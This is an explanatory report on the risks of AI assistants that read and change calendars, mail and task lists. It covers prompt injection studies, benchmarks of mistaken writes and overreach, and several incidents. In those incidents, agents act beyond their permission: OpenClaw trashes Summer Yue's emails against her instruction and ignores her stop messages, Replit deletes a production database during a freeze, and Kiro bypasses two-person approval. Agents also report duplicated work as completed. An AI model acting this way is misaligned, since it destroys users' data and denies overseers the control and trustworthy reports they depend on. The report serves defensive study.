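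The position of the planted text also matters. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) used 20 scenarios, including leaks of calendar data and redirected emails. Against GPT-4o-mini, instructions that appeared in the first of five turns succeeded 60% of the time, and those in the fifth never did. An agent may finish its work before it reaches the later text, so this drop does not show that the model became more careful. Claude Haiku followed none of the instructions, partly because it called tools less often. At least part of the study used 20 runs per condition, so an attack that occasionally works could still have scored zero. Even a 1% success rate would matter to someone whose assistant reads mail every morning if an attacker could send a hundred messages.

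The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more demanding method, used by the company Gray Swan. Gray Swan collected 85 real runs of coding and personal agents and found places in each where an outsider could reasonably insert text. It then replayed the runs from those places, inserting an instruction written by Shade, an attacking agent it had trained on techniques from real attacks. An attack counted as successful if the model did what the attacker wanted. Gray Swan trained Shade against Anthropic's Claude models, so its attacks may work better on Claude than on other models, and the report advises caution in comparing the models.

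### Limiting what the assistant sees and where it can send it

The most direct defence is to withhold records the task does not need. To find a free slot on Friday, the assistant needs only the times when the person is busy, which Google's free/busy scope provides. It then does not learn about the dentist or read text from a stranger's invitation. The *AC4A* prototype can limit reading to a single month. Access is narrower still in the calendar arrangement where a person forwards one email to the assistant's own account, because the assistant never sees the rest of the mailbox. Narrow access also limits what the assistant can do. With only one forwarded email, it would never have found the tax notice.

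A service can also hide fields within a record. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Can Now Access Your Bank Account* reports that ChatGPT's bank connection cannot access full account numbers or make transactions. These limits make a leak less dangerous, but they would not have protected Mac, because the summary he wanted required his balances and spending to be visible. In a calendar, leaving out event descriptions removes the field with the most room for a planted instruction. Titles remain a risk, since Nassi and colleagues needed only the subject of an invitation for their attack. Superego's method is a stronger limit for some questions. When the function returns only weekly counts, no title reaches the model, but the model will still need an event's text to answer a question about what the event is for.

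An assistant rarely needs security codes, so a program between the mailbox and the model can withhold messages that contain login codes or password-reset links. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* describes earlier systems, including one called AirGapAgent, that redact private data before outside services can see it. Withholding the whole message is safer, because a filter that removes only short numbers would miss reset links and might hide a restaurant's booking reference. A mailbox filter does not protect anything the assistant can read on the screen, including codes that arrive by text message. Jason Aten, a columnist, reported that Muse had watched the notifications on his Mac, including those from Messages. Meta replied that users have to enable two separate settings first, but Aten said he had not granted those permissions. On 2 October 2026, Apple announced new controls over agents'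 access to apps such as mail and messages, according to the Los Angeles Times.

Since some private or untrusted text will always reach the assistant, the remaining defence is to control where data can go. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents that work with data, argues that developers must govern privacy across the whole run, because checking the final output is not enough. Information flow control, the approach in the title of *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, attaches labels to data and checks them before the data goes anywhere. A simple version applies one label to the whole session. Once the assistant has read an email from outside, the host stops running any tool that could carry data out, such as web requests, outgoing mail and chat posts. The assistant can still tell its owner that the clinic has a free slot on Friday, but it can't write to the clinic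 in the same session. The owner does that or starts a new session containing only the chosen time.

This rule works only if it covers every channel through which data can leave. Mac's finance agent had no connection to Slack, but a rule that blocked only Slack and email would have let it pass his balances to the agent that was connected. The host therefore has to treat messages to other agents, files on a shared computer and the assistant's own notes as outgoing channels too. If the assistant copies a planted instruction into its notes, the next session will read it with the web and outgoing mail switched back on, unless the host keeps the label attached to the note.

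## What goes wrong when an assistant changes records directly

With full write access, the assistant can carry out all of Monday's request. It moves the dentist appointment to Friday at 14:00, deletes the 12 overdue tasks and reports that the clash is gone and the list is clear. Nobody has told the clinic, so the person misses the real appointment on Thursday and turns up unexpectedly on Friday. One of the deleted tasks was "electricity bill". The assistant treated it as done because the mailbox contained a payment receipt, but that receipt was for the previous quarter. The task was the person's only reminder of the new bill.

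The person had allowed both kinds of change, and every call succeeded. Before Monday, the calendar showed an overlap and the task list showed an overdue item. The assistant removed both warnings but left the bill unpaid and the clinic misinformed. Assistants also take actions that nobody allowed, which is a separate problem.

### Errors in a single change

An assistant changes an event by searching for it and copying its identifier into a tool call. If the person and their daughter both see a dentist that week, a search for "dentist" returns two events, and the assistant may move the daughter's. It may also miss the right event because many search tools return only the first few matches. Styles and Miller (2026), in *WorkBench Revisited*, tested 24 models on a simulated calendar, mailbox and task board whose search tools mostly return at most five results. Some models received five events,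 took them for the complete list and stopped searching. The best models no longer updated the wrong event, but the simulated calendar had 300 events and so contained fewer similar ones than a real calendar with years of history.

An assistant can also find the right records but misjudge which of them the request covers. In one WorkBench task, the user asked the model to book a meeting with a colleague if he had any overdue tasks. The colleague had two tasks due that day and none overdue, but the model booked the meeting anyway. If it misread "clear out the overdue tasks" in the same way, it would also delete tasks due that day.

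An assistant can also change a whole series of recurring events when asked to change one. Calendars usually store a weekly review as one master event with a repetition rule, plus exceptions for individual dates. If the person asks to move this Thursday's review and the assistant's call uses the master event's identifier, every review moves. Thursday looks right, so the person may not notice until the following week. *AuthorityLens* (2026), which defines correct results for common office actions, requires that cancelling one date in a series of three leave the other two dates and the repetition rule unchanged. Moving "this review and all later ones" is harder because the program typically has to end the old series and start a new one. If the second step fails, the later meetings disappear.

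Time zones cause errors of an hour or more in entries that look normal. When clocks go forward, one minute after 1:59 is 3:00, and countries change their clocks on different dates. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tested small models on 500 realistic questions that concentrate on such cases. GPT-5-nano answered 73.2% exactly right and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 57.8%. Larger models probably do better, and most appointments don't involve these cases. *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025) examined 200 wrong answers from an older model, Llama3-70B, to questions about the time in different places. In 48.2% of them, the model used the wrong offset for at least one place. In another 22.3%, it used the right offsets but miscalculated the difference.

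The assistant may also overwrite somebody else's edit. Suppose it reads the guest list for a review meeting, and a colleague then adds a guest. If the assistant adds another guest by saving its old list with one more name, the colleague's guest disappears from the list, and neither the colleague nor the assistant gets an error message. A version check prevents this by rejecting the assistant's edit if the record has changed since the assistant read it.

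Changes can also have effects outside the records. Moving the review may notify its four guests, and moving it back would then notify them again. *AuthorityLens* treats inviting people as a separate action and excludes sending invitations from its definitions of creating and moving an event.

In a bulk operation, the assistant repeats one mistake on every item. If it reads "clear out" as "delete" when the person meant "give them new dates", it deletes all 12 tasks. A single call can also affect many items. In one *ClawsBench* task (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026), a folder contained confidential contracts, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite shared them with a single call in all 10 runs with one setup. In another task, a user asked for a one-time mailbox cleanup and Claude Opus 4.6 created more than 23 permanent filters. A mistaken filter keeps doing damage as new mail arrives.

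### Duplicates after a lost reply

A request can succeed without the assistant finding out. Suppose the calendar creates an appointment but its reply gets lost. The assistant sees a timeout, just as it would if the request had never arrived. If it tries again, it may create a duplicate, and if it gives up, the appointment may be missing.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models in 25,930 runs on six simulated services, including mail, billing and support tickets. The simulator interfered with chosen calls and logged every action that took effect. When only the reply was lost, frontier models checked the record before trying again and duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, while two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. Checking didn't help when the request was still in transit. The assistant found no sign of the action and repeated the call, and then the original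 arrived as well. Frontier models produced duplicates in 56% of these runs. When the network delivered a single request twice without any error message, duplicates occurred in 74% of frontier models' runs.

Li proves that checking cannot solve the problem of late requests unless the service limits how long a request can stay in transit. The assistant must repeat a lost call to finish the task, but it can't tell a lost call from a late one until the late one takes effect. Waiting two minutes before checking worked almost perfectly when every delay was 90 seconds. When delays ranged up to two hours, 16% of runs still produced duplicates even when the assistant waited an hour before checking.

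Payment services already have a better remedy, the idempotency key. The caller attaches a unique code to a request, and the service carries out the request at most once, answering any repeat that has the same code with the original result. When Li let every kind of write accept a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. A calendar can prevent duplicates similarly by letting the caller choose a new event's identifier and rejecting a second event with that identifier.

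The remaining duplicates came from runs in which the model sent its first attempt without a key or changed the key on the retry. Small differences in wording can cause such errors. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave models a valid key and an irrelevant one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the irrelevant key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra reused the valid key every time.

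It is safer for the assistant's program to create the key and keep it for any retry. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the assistant's identity, the type of action, its content and a time window. With this formula, a retry gets a new key if its title changes from "Dentist" to "Dentist appointment" or if it falls in the next time window. A program can avoid both problems by storing the key with the original request.

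Many programs automatically repeat a failed call before the model receives the error. In Li's experiments, doing this without keys lowered the share of runs in which every required action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%.

### How often assistants make unintended changes

To count unintended changes, researchers build a simulated office, let the assistant work in it and compare the final records with the correct ones. According to *ProST* (2025), the 2024 benchmark AppWorld has 750 tasks in nine simulated everyday apps, including Gmail and the task manager Todoist, and uses hand-written tests to check the final database. *WorkBench* (2024) compares five databases, including a calendar, a mailbox and a task board, with the one correct outcome of each task.

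Styles and Miller reran WorkBench's 690 tasks in June 2026. They counted a harmful side effect whenever an assistant took a wrong action, such as emailing the wrong person.

| Model | Tasks completed | Tasks with harmful side effects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2024 run) | 43% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 38.3% | 44.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5 | 84.3% | 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.3% | 8.8% |
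| GPT-5.5 | 94.9% | 3.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.7% | 1.9% |

Part of the gain since 2024 comes from corrections to the benchmark, which raised GPT-4's score from 49% to 57% in a like-for-like comparison. The tasks have also been public for two years, so newer models may have seen them in training. The best models rarely fail, but when they do, they usually leave something wrong in the records. In Styles and Miller's figures, Claude Fable 5 failed about 16 tasks, and about 13 of those failures involved a harmful change. This contradicts their claim that the strongest assistants now fail almost entirely in harmless ways.

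Some benchmarks also miss unintended changes. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, took correct solutions to 48 AppWorld tasks and repeated the last write in each. In six tasks this created an extra record, such as a second payment request to a colleague, and the run still passed AppWorld's tests. In WorkArena, which tests assistants on a business website, 36 runs filled in a form field that the task didn't ask for, and all 36 passed when the check ran once after submission. Abrich chose these edits after reading the checking code, so the counts don't measure how often assistants make such errors. But developers who use AppWorld's tests as training rewards would not penalize a model for duplicates like these.

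Simple rules can close this gap. For each of the two affected types of task, Abrich added one rule on how many new records a run should create, and the rules caught all six duplicates without rejecting a correct run. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) checks more broadly, comparing the whole final database with the expected one in 507 business cases and flagging duplicates and changes to unrelated items. At least one newer benchmark, *AppWorld-UL* (2026), still doesn't test how assistants handle time zones, because it tells them to assume a single default zone.

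Assistants do worse on harder tests than on WorkBench. ClawsBench simulates Gmail, Google Calendar, Docs, Drive and Slack, and reproduces many of their quirks. With full instructions for using these services, assistants completed 39% to 64% of the ordinary tasks and took unsafe actions in 7% to 33% of runs on tasks designed to provoke them. Some of those tasks included planted instructions, so the second range doesn't measure how often assistants make honest mistakes. Only three of the 44 tasks involve the calendar alone, and none of those measures safety. On tasks that span several services, assistants' success rate was 23 points lower than on the others, and their unsafe action rate was about 10 points higher. Moving a dentist appointment and emailing the clinic about it would be a task of this kind.

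*OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) has 420 tasks, each confined to one business function, such as finance or personnel. A run passed only if both the assistant's answer and the final database were right. Across 124 combinations of model and software, pass rates ranged from 22.6% to 76.4%, with a median of 67.9%. Every combination did best on tasks with one direct request and worse on those where a later step depends on an earlier one.

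### How a wrong record becomes a fact

The assistant's own report seldom reveals these errors. In 90% of Li's runs that produced a duplicate, the assistant reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain.

The next session starts from the altered records. The assistant reads "Dentist, Friday 14:00", keeps the afternoon free, emails a colleague that the person will be out, and saves a note that the checkup took place on Friday. The calendar entry, email and note now agree, but all three come from the same call. If the person corrects the calendar, the email and the note stay wrong. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in the stores where assistants keep lessons from past work. A faulty lesson influences later sessions, the assistant summarises those sessions into new lessons, and deleting the original doesn't remove the new ones.

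Other experiments plant an error and measure its effect. *MemDoctor* (2026) changed stored values in the memory of an assistant built on a mid-sized open model. The changes raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record. The rate rose by 10 points where other records still supported the right answer and by 68 where none did. The electricity bill is an example of the second case, because the deleted task was the only record that the bill was unpaid.

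*Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) planted one wrong subtotal in a running ledger that a model compressed and reread at each step. In the longest chains, the error made about seven of eight later steps wrong for both models tested, and correcting it at the end fixed little. Chains without a planted error had no errors. The compressed notes had dropped the figures behind the subtotal, so the models could not recalculate it. This is a reason to keep the clinic's confirmation email linked to the calendar appointment.

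In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), an assistant kept adding records to a store based on what it had already read there. It acted in good faith, and no attacker was involved after the first step, but 99% of the records in the store ended up false. Errors in shared calendars should be caught more often than errors in these closed stores, because other people read the calendars and a colleague left waiting alone in a meeting room will complain. But nobody else reads a private task list, and when a reminder is deleted, even its owner sees no sign that it is missing.

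### Documents that the model rewrites

A calendar stores each event separately, so a tool that changes one event leaves the others alone. Many people instead keep their plans and tasks in one long note, and a model that edits the note may write out the whole text again each time.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how repeated editing by language models changes documents. They collected real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers and recipes, and paired each edit with its reverse. For example, a model splits a ledger into one file per spending category, then merges the files back in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. After 10 such pairs, or 20 edits, a program compared the content with the original, ignoring differences of form such as 200 g written as 0.2 kg.

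By this measure, the 19 models had lost half of the content on average. The three strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had lost about a quarter. About 80% of the damage came from a few rounds that each lowered the score by at least 10 points. Weaker models mainly left things out, whereas the strongest mainly kept items but got their content wrong. A reader may notice a missing paragraph but probably won't notice a wrong amount in a ledger that looks complete. The four models tested with file and code tools scored six points lower on average when they used them. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 preserved 91% of the content in documents of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) but 60% in documents ten times as long.

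Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the benchmark a stress test and says that commercial systems can add checks between edits. The result is a poor guide to how fast a person's notes would degrade, since few people ask for 20 drastic rearrangements in a row without checking the results. OpenAI's models improved from 14.7% to 71.5% on the test in 16 months, so models newer than GPT-5.4 probably do better. The findings are still a reason to keep tasks as separate entries or in short files rather than in one long document.

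### Rules that ordinary code can enforce

The program that runs the tools can prevent many of these errors without a person's help. The model decides which event to move and roughly when, and ordinary code works out any detail that has one correct answer.

| Error | Rule in the program | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete search | The search tool gives the total number of matches, and the program refuses a change until the assistant has read them all | A wrong choice between two events that the assistant has seen |
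| Whole series changed | One tool changes a single date and another changes the series | A misreading of which one the person meant |
| Time zone | The model supplies a local time and a place, and a code library works out the offset | The wrong place |
| New clash | The program compares the new time with every connected calendar and refuses an overlap | Commitments in an app that the assistant cannot read |
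| Unwanted notices | The tool for moving events leaves guests and notices alone | Guests who needed to know |
| Duplicate | The program attaches a key and reuses it on every retry | Services that do not accept keys |

These rules have precedents in the benchmarks. Styles and Miller raised the limit on task searches from five results to 200, because five were too few for an assistant to count each person's tasks. The synthetic questions in *When 1+1 ≠ 2* come from a program that uses a standard time zone library, so ordinary code can produce the answers that the models get wrong.

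A program could also apply Abrich's count rule while the assistant is running. Moving one appointment should change one event, create none and delete none. If a proposed set of calls would do anything else, the program can refuse it. An assistant that creates Friday's appointment without deleting Thursday's would fail this check. One that moves the daughter's appointment instead would pass, because that also changes exactly one event.

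Bulk limits make a mistake smaller but not less likely. If the program allows three deletions per request and the assistant picks three of the 12 tasks at random, it still has a one-in-four chance of deleting the electricity bill. The program has to count deletions across the whole request, because an assistant limited to three per call could delete all 12 tasks in four calls. It should also treat a mail filter as a bulk change, because one filter can affect thousands of future messages. A program can go further and replace the deletion tool for tasks with one that only marks them as done, which keeps the entry and makes the change easy to undo.

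Validation rules can catch an end time before a start time or a meeting at three in the morning, but they can't catch a dentist appointment wrongly moved to Friday at 14:00, because that is a valid time. To prevent this, the calendar entry needs a field that marks it as a copy of somebody else's record. The program could then block the move and add a task to call the clinic instead.

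## Whether instructions and training keep an assistant within its permission

Rules in ordinary code prevent only the mistakes that a developer has foreseen. It would take less work to give the assistant full write access and tell it to suggest changes without making them, since nobody would have to build anything. On Monday the person could have typed, "Tell me which overdue tasks you would delete, but don't touch them until I answer." An assistant that always obeyed would then have proposal access in practice.

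Like any instruction, the sentence does not block a deletion call. A program outside the model checks permissions on each call, and the result does not depend on how the model understood the request. An instruction is text in the model's context. It protects the tasks only if it is still there when the model chooses its next call, and the model reads it as the person meant it and follows it.

Kanchi's *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) similarly distinguishes what a platform lets people do from what their job is. An engineer who can restart every team's service causes an incident by restarting another team's without a request, even though the software allowed it. Employers trust engineers to know this. An assistant that has write access but is told to wait needs the same kind of trust.

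### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence lab, works on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an assistant that ran on her Mac mini and took messages from her phone. *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* (Windows Central) reports that it had worked well for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, and that she had grown overconfident. She then gave it her real inbox. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes her request to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to".

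The assistant moved hundreds of emails to the trash or the archive without showing her a plan. The screenshot that Willison describes includes a command, which the assistant had labelled the "nuclear option", to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list.

Yue blames compaction. Analytics Insight's *Meta AI Researcher Flags OpenClaw Agent Mishap, Raises Safety Concerns* describes this as what happens when the running record of a session grows too large and the assistant begins to summarise it. On her account, the failure went roughly like this:

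1. Her request entered the context with its condition attached.
2. The assistant read the inbox, and each batch of emails filled more of the context.
3. When the context was nearly full, OpenClaw replaced older text with a summary.
4. The summary left out the condition that the assistant must wait.
5. The model carried on from the summary, where no condition remained to hold it back.

The toy inbox was too small to reach step 3, so weeks of good behaviour there were no evidence of how the assistant would behave in the real inbox.

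Yue's explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Before the incident, she had deleted every "be proactive" line she could find in OpenClaw's instruction files, but she said she might have missed one. The assistant's own account neither confirms her explanation nor rules it out. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes it as replying that it remembered her rule and had violated it, which is hard to reconcile with a lost instruction. But Yue had just repeated the rule in her question, so the model could have given that answer even if it had lost the original instruction. It added that it had saved the rule in its memory file as a "hard rule". If OpenClaw loads that file again after each compaction, the rule will survive the next one, but the model can still break it.

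Yue also could not stop the assistant from her phone. Between 18:00 and 18:03 she asked what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The commands continued until she ran to the Mac mini and killed every process on it.

Yue's messages probably failed to stop the program because they were not on its list of stop commands. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the record of a code change, shows that the program previously halted a run only if the entire message was "/stop" or one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. "Stop" alone would therefore have worked. OpenClaw (2026) listed the added phrases in its notes for version 2026.2.24, and they include all three of her commands. The record does not mention Yue, and it is not certain which version she was running, but the overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence.

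A stop command, like a permission, can be enforced by the program or left to the model. When a message matches the list of stop phrases, the program ends the run. By default, any other message sent during a run goes to the model at its next step, according to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. "Leave my mail alone" would then be another instruction to a model that has already failed to follow one. With a stop button handled by the program, the person would not have to guess the right phrase.

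Yue's request needed only read access. With a token limited to Gmail's read-only scope, the assistant could still have lost her instruction and given her a strange list of suggestions, but it could not have moved or deleted her emails.

Assistants also break instructions without any sign of compaction. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, describe how a coding agent from Replit deleted a company founder's production database in July 2025. The founder had declared a freeze on all changes, and the agent reported that it had acted "without permission". Wang and colleagues sorted 695 documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure. They found that what a person can see, stop and undo depends on the agent's setup as well as the model.

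### AuthorizationBench

Overreach here means an action outside what the person asked for or allowed, whether or not it does harm. Single incidents show that overreach happens, but not how readily. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured it with a benchmark called AuthorizationBench.

The study started from 44 real cases of overreach found in news reports, online forums, legal and policy documents, and research papers. For each case, it lists the person's instruction, what would count as finishing the task, and the specific actions that would count as overreach. In one case, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent completes the task by finding the fix, but overreaches by using the user's account to post a reply that contains sensitive code.

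Zhang and colleagues turned the cases into 44 simulated tasks and produced 242 variations by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. They sorted the pressures into 14 kinds. Several of these could easily arise from Monday's request:

| Pressure | What it might look like |
|---|---|
| Vague scope | "Clear out the overdue tasks" leaves open whether to delete them |
| A lapsed instruction | In spring the person said to decline all Friday invitations, and the note is still in the assistant's memory |
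| Too much text | A condition from the start of the session gets lost among hundreds of emails |
| A tempting neighbour | A task due today sits next to the overdue ones and looks finished |
| An inconvenient proper route | The task list allows one deletion at a time, but a bulk command would clear everything |
| Somebody else's reasoning | A colleague writes that the person surely won't mind if the review moves |

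Two of the 14 are malicious. In one, planted text instructs the assistant to take the forbidden action, and in the other, a forged policy or approval makes the action look permitted.

The sandbox deliberately leaves forbidden actions possible, so an agent that should not delete files can still delete them, because the benchmark measures what the model does when nothing stops it. Every task also has a permitted way to finish. Another model plays the user and answers the agent's questions. It agrees to proposals within the task, refuses forbidden actions, and never warns the agent unprompted.

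Zhang and colleagues ran the 286 tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. They ran each model in three agent programs, at a low and a high setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before acting. That made 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 judged each run, and a person who checked 100 of its judgments agreed with it on overreach in 97.

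The agents overreached in 19.2% of runs. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's agent program. The program around the model also made a difference, with GPT-5.6 Sol overreaching in about 14% of runs in two of the programs and in 18.9% in Anthropic's.

Of the 6,327 runs in which the agent completed its task, 19.1% included overreach, almost exactly the overall rate, so someone who checks only that the task is done will miss it. Some overreach involved only reading. For example, when a user asked for a quarterly target figure that was in the agent's workspace, Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the home directory outside the workspace and read a private finance file.

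Zhang and colleagues say that a user who delegates five tasks can expect overreach in one of them. But they built every task around a situation in which an agent had already gone wrong, so that rate doesn't necessarily apply to ordinary errands such as listing Thursday's events. The benchmark can also undercount overreach, because the judge looked only for the forbidden actions listed for each task and would miss any that nobody had anticipated.

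The comparisons within the benchmark are more informative than the overall rate:

| Comparison | Runs with overreach | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Low and high reasoning effort | 19.3% and 19.1% | All runs |
| Ordinary pressure and malicious text | 23.5% and 17.6% | 87 matched pairs of tasks |
| Forbidden action harmful and harmless | 17.9% and 20.8% | 91 matched pairs of tasks |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing and did not | 14.0% and 21.6% | All runs, sorted by what the agent did |

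The overall rates for reasoning effort are nearly equal, but two models changed in opposite directions. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. A person therefore can't count on the higher setting to keep an assistant within its task. More reasoning gives a model more chance to notice a limit, but also more chance to find a reason to go past it.

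All four models overreached more under ordinary pressure than under malicious text, possibly because developers train models specifically to resist planted instructions. Attacks still succeeded in more than a sixth of these runs, so defences against them are needed too. But a defence that looks only for attackers would not have helped Yue, whose problem was too many emails.

The difference between harmful and harmless overreach could be due to chance, so it is not clear that the models were more careful when a forbidden action would do direct damage, such as losing data or exposing private information. Harmless overreach still matters. If an assistant deletes promotional emails when it was only supposed to recommend deletions, the person loses nothing of value but learns that the assistant does not wait for approval.

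### Does asking first help?

Agents that consulted the simulated user before finishing overreached less often, even after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, agent program, reasoning effort and type of task. Asking may not have caused the difference, because the agents chose when to ask and the runs in which they asked may have differed in other ways. For example, a model that has noticed a limit is more likely both to ask about it and to respect it.

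The timing of the agents' questions also complicates the result. The agent asked the user something in 313 of the runs with overreach, but in 214 of these, every question came after the first forbidden action. In the other 99, the agent asked before it overreached, a small number compared with the more than 2,000 runs with questions. This comparison probably makes asking look more effective than it is, because an agent that oversteps in its first move has had no opportunity to ask.

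Models that asked the user more often did not reliably overreach less. Claude Sonnet 5 consulted the user in 45.6% of its runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 8.3%, yet their overreach rates were about 18% and 20%. A model can ask many questions without asking about the action that exceeds its permission. To test whether asking reduces overreach, researchers would have to require it in some runs and not in others. The simulated user is also more reliable than a real one, who may be asleep or may approve the overreach.

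### What users complain about

Assistants can ask too much as well as too little. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked for both complaints in 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to pick out posts about agents departing from what their users expected, and to label each relevant excerpt with one of 23 kinds of failure. This produced 6,623 excerpts from 4,367 posts.

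| Complaint | Excerpts | Share of all failure excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Misreported what it had done | 679 | 10.3% |
| Took on work outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 81 | 1.2% |

These figures are shares of complaints, so 4.2% is not the share of tasks in which agents act without asking, or of users who have had this happen. Complaints about acting without asking outnumber those about needless questions by more than three to one, but people are more likely to post about a deleted folder than about an extra click. Most of the larger communities discuss coding, and few posts concern calendars or mail.

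Mittal and colleagues tested how well the posts reflect experience by showing 73 regular users of AI agents short descriptions of the failures and asking which they had experienced. The ranking by number of excerpts had no relation to the ranking by users' experience. The survey is better evidence of how people feel about each failure, although only 14 to 17 people rated each one. They gave needless asking an average of 1.9 on a five-point scale of seriousness, one of the lowest scores, and placed acting without asking among the failures both serious and hard to notice. A single unnecessary question therefore seems to do little harm, though these ratings don't show what happens to people's attention after many questions.

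Respondents who had experienced a failure suggested changing the assistant's instructions more often than any other lasting remedy. Those who had only imagined a failure were more inclined to change the assistant's permissions. Rewriting a prompt is quick and leaves the assistant as useful as before, which may explain the first group's preference, but it still relies on instructions, which had already failed in Yue's case.

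### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic train their models using published documents that describe how the models should behave. In the late 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to act within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user, explicitly or implicitly. The scope covers which smaller goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause for approval. Models should keep side effects small, tell the user about them, and take particular care over steps that are hard to reverse, such as deleting data or sending email.

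Anthropic makes similar demands in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. Claude should stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do, and be honest about what it did and did not do, including its mistakes. Anthropic argues that pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile before a destructive step. It also tells Claude not to check in more often than a simple task requires.

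Under either document, Yue's assistant should have waited. The guidance on irreversible steps might not have been enough, since a person can usually restore email from the trash, but the guidance on scope applies whether or not a step is reversible. Neither document sets a threshold for when a question is worth interrupting the user for, so the model has to make that harder judgment. Going by Monday's request, moving a dentist appointment could be seen as a simple task or as a step that calls for confirmation.

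The benchmark results suggest that training has only partly instilled this guidance. GPT-5.6 Sol overreached in 15.4% of its runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 18%, compared with about 24% for GLM 5.3, the worst of the four. The evidence also suggests that assistants don't report their work reliably. Misreported work is the second most common complaint in the table above, and in Li's experiments on lost replies, assistants usually reported a task as completed even when they had duplicated an action. So the person can't rely on the model's summary of its work and needs a record of changes that the program writes from the calls themselves.

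### Training and enforced limits

After Yue's post, several people on X argued that prompts can't be trusted as security guardrails. A stronger version of this view is that only enforced limits count. Those who put more faith in training have two good replies. The first is that permissions are too coarse to express what a person wants, since the same tool moves the dentist appointment and the review. Kanchi argues that organisations cannot rewrite their access rules for every task, so they need agents that respect an assignment even when the software would let them ignore it. The second is that compaction can drop the sentence "wait until I tell you to" from a summary, but it can't remove a habit of checking before a bulk deletion, because training has built that habit into the model.

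Some evidence suggests that newer models behave better. Kanchi gave two copies of the same model separate jobs on shared systems, where the software permitted each to interfere with the other's job. In one setting, each copy prepares a software release, and a copy that has fallen behind can cancel the other's work. Earlier models did this in about nine of ten runs when the conditions were most tempting. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, both newer than the Claude model in AuthorizationBench, did so in none of 100 runs. The Reddit posts are weaker evidence of improvement. Over the 18 months, failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% of the complaints, although a share can also fall because people complain more about something else.

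The reasons given in the newer models' refusals were mostly about harm to the other agent, and seldom about the work not being theirs. A model that holds back only when it detects harm may still archive a few low-priority emails that its user wanted to review first. Zero in 100 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At a rate of 1%, someone who gives an assistant ten tasks a day would have about a 95% chance of at least one overreach within a month, if the tasks are independent.

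Kanchi also found that the way a program presents an action can matter as much as the model's judgment. Three earlier models never interfered when the program left interference off its list of suggested actions, although the tool was available throughout. When the list included interference and its benefit, and the agents were competing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs. The effect may be smaller for a personal assistant, which has no rival. Still, a program that prints "delete" beside every overdue task suggests deletion to the model, and its developer could leave the word out without losing anything.

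Enforced limits did stop the interference. Kanchi tried a fixed check in ordinary code and a second model that judged each action before it ran, and both blocked every attempt. Neither prevented harm done through permitted actions. In another setting, two agents each handled a security incident and competed for one escalation slot. An agent could take the slot by exaggerating the severity of its incident, and both checks allowed this because the incident was its own. The misplaced dentist appointment is the same kind of harm, because the person had allowed the assistant to edit the calendar.

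An enforced limit also has to apply to the access the assistant actually holds. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the rule that two people must approve production changes, and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. If the agent had been limited to its own token with narrow permissions, it could not have used the engineer's access.

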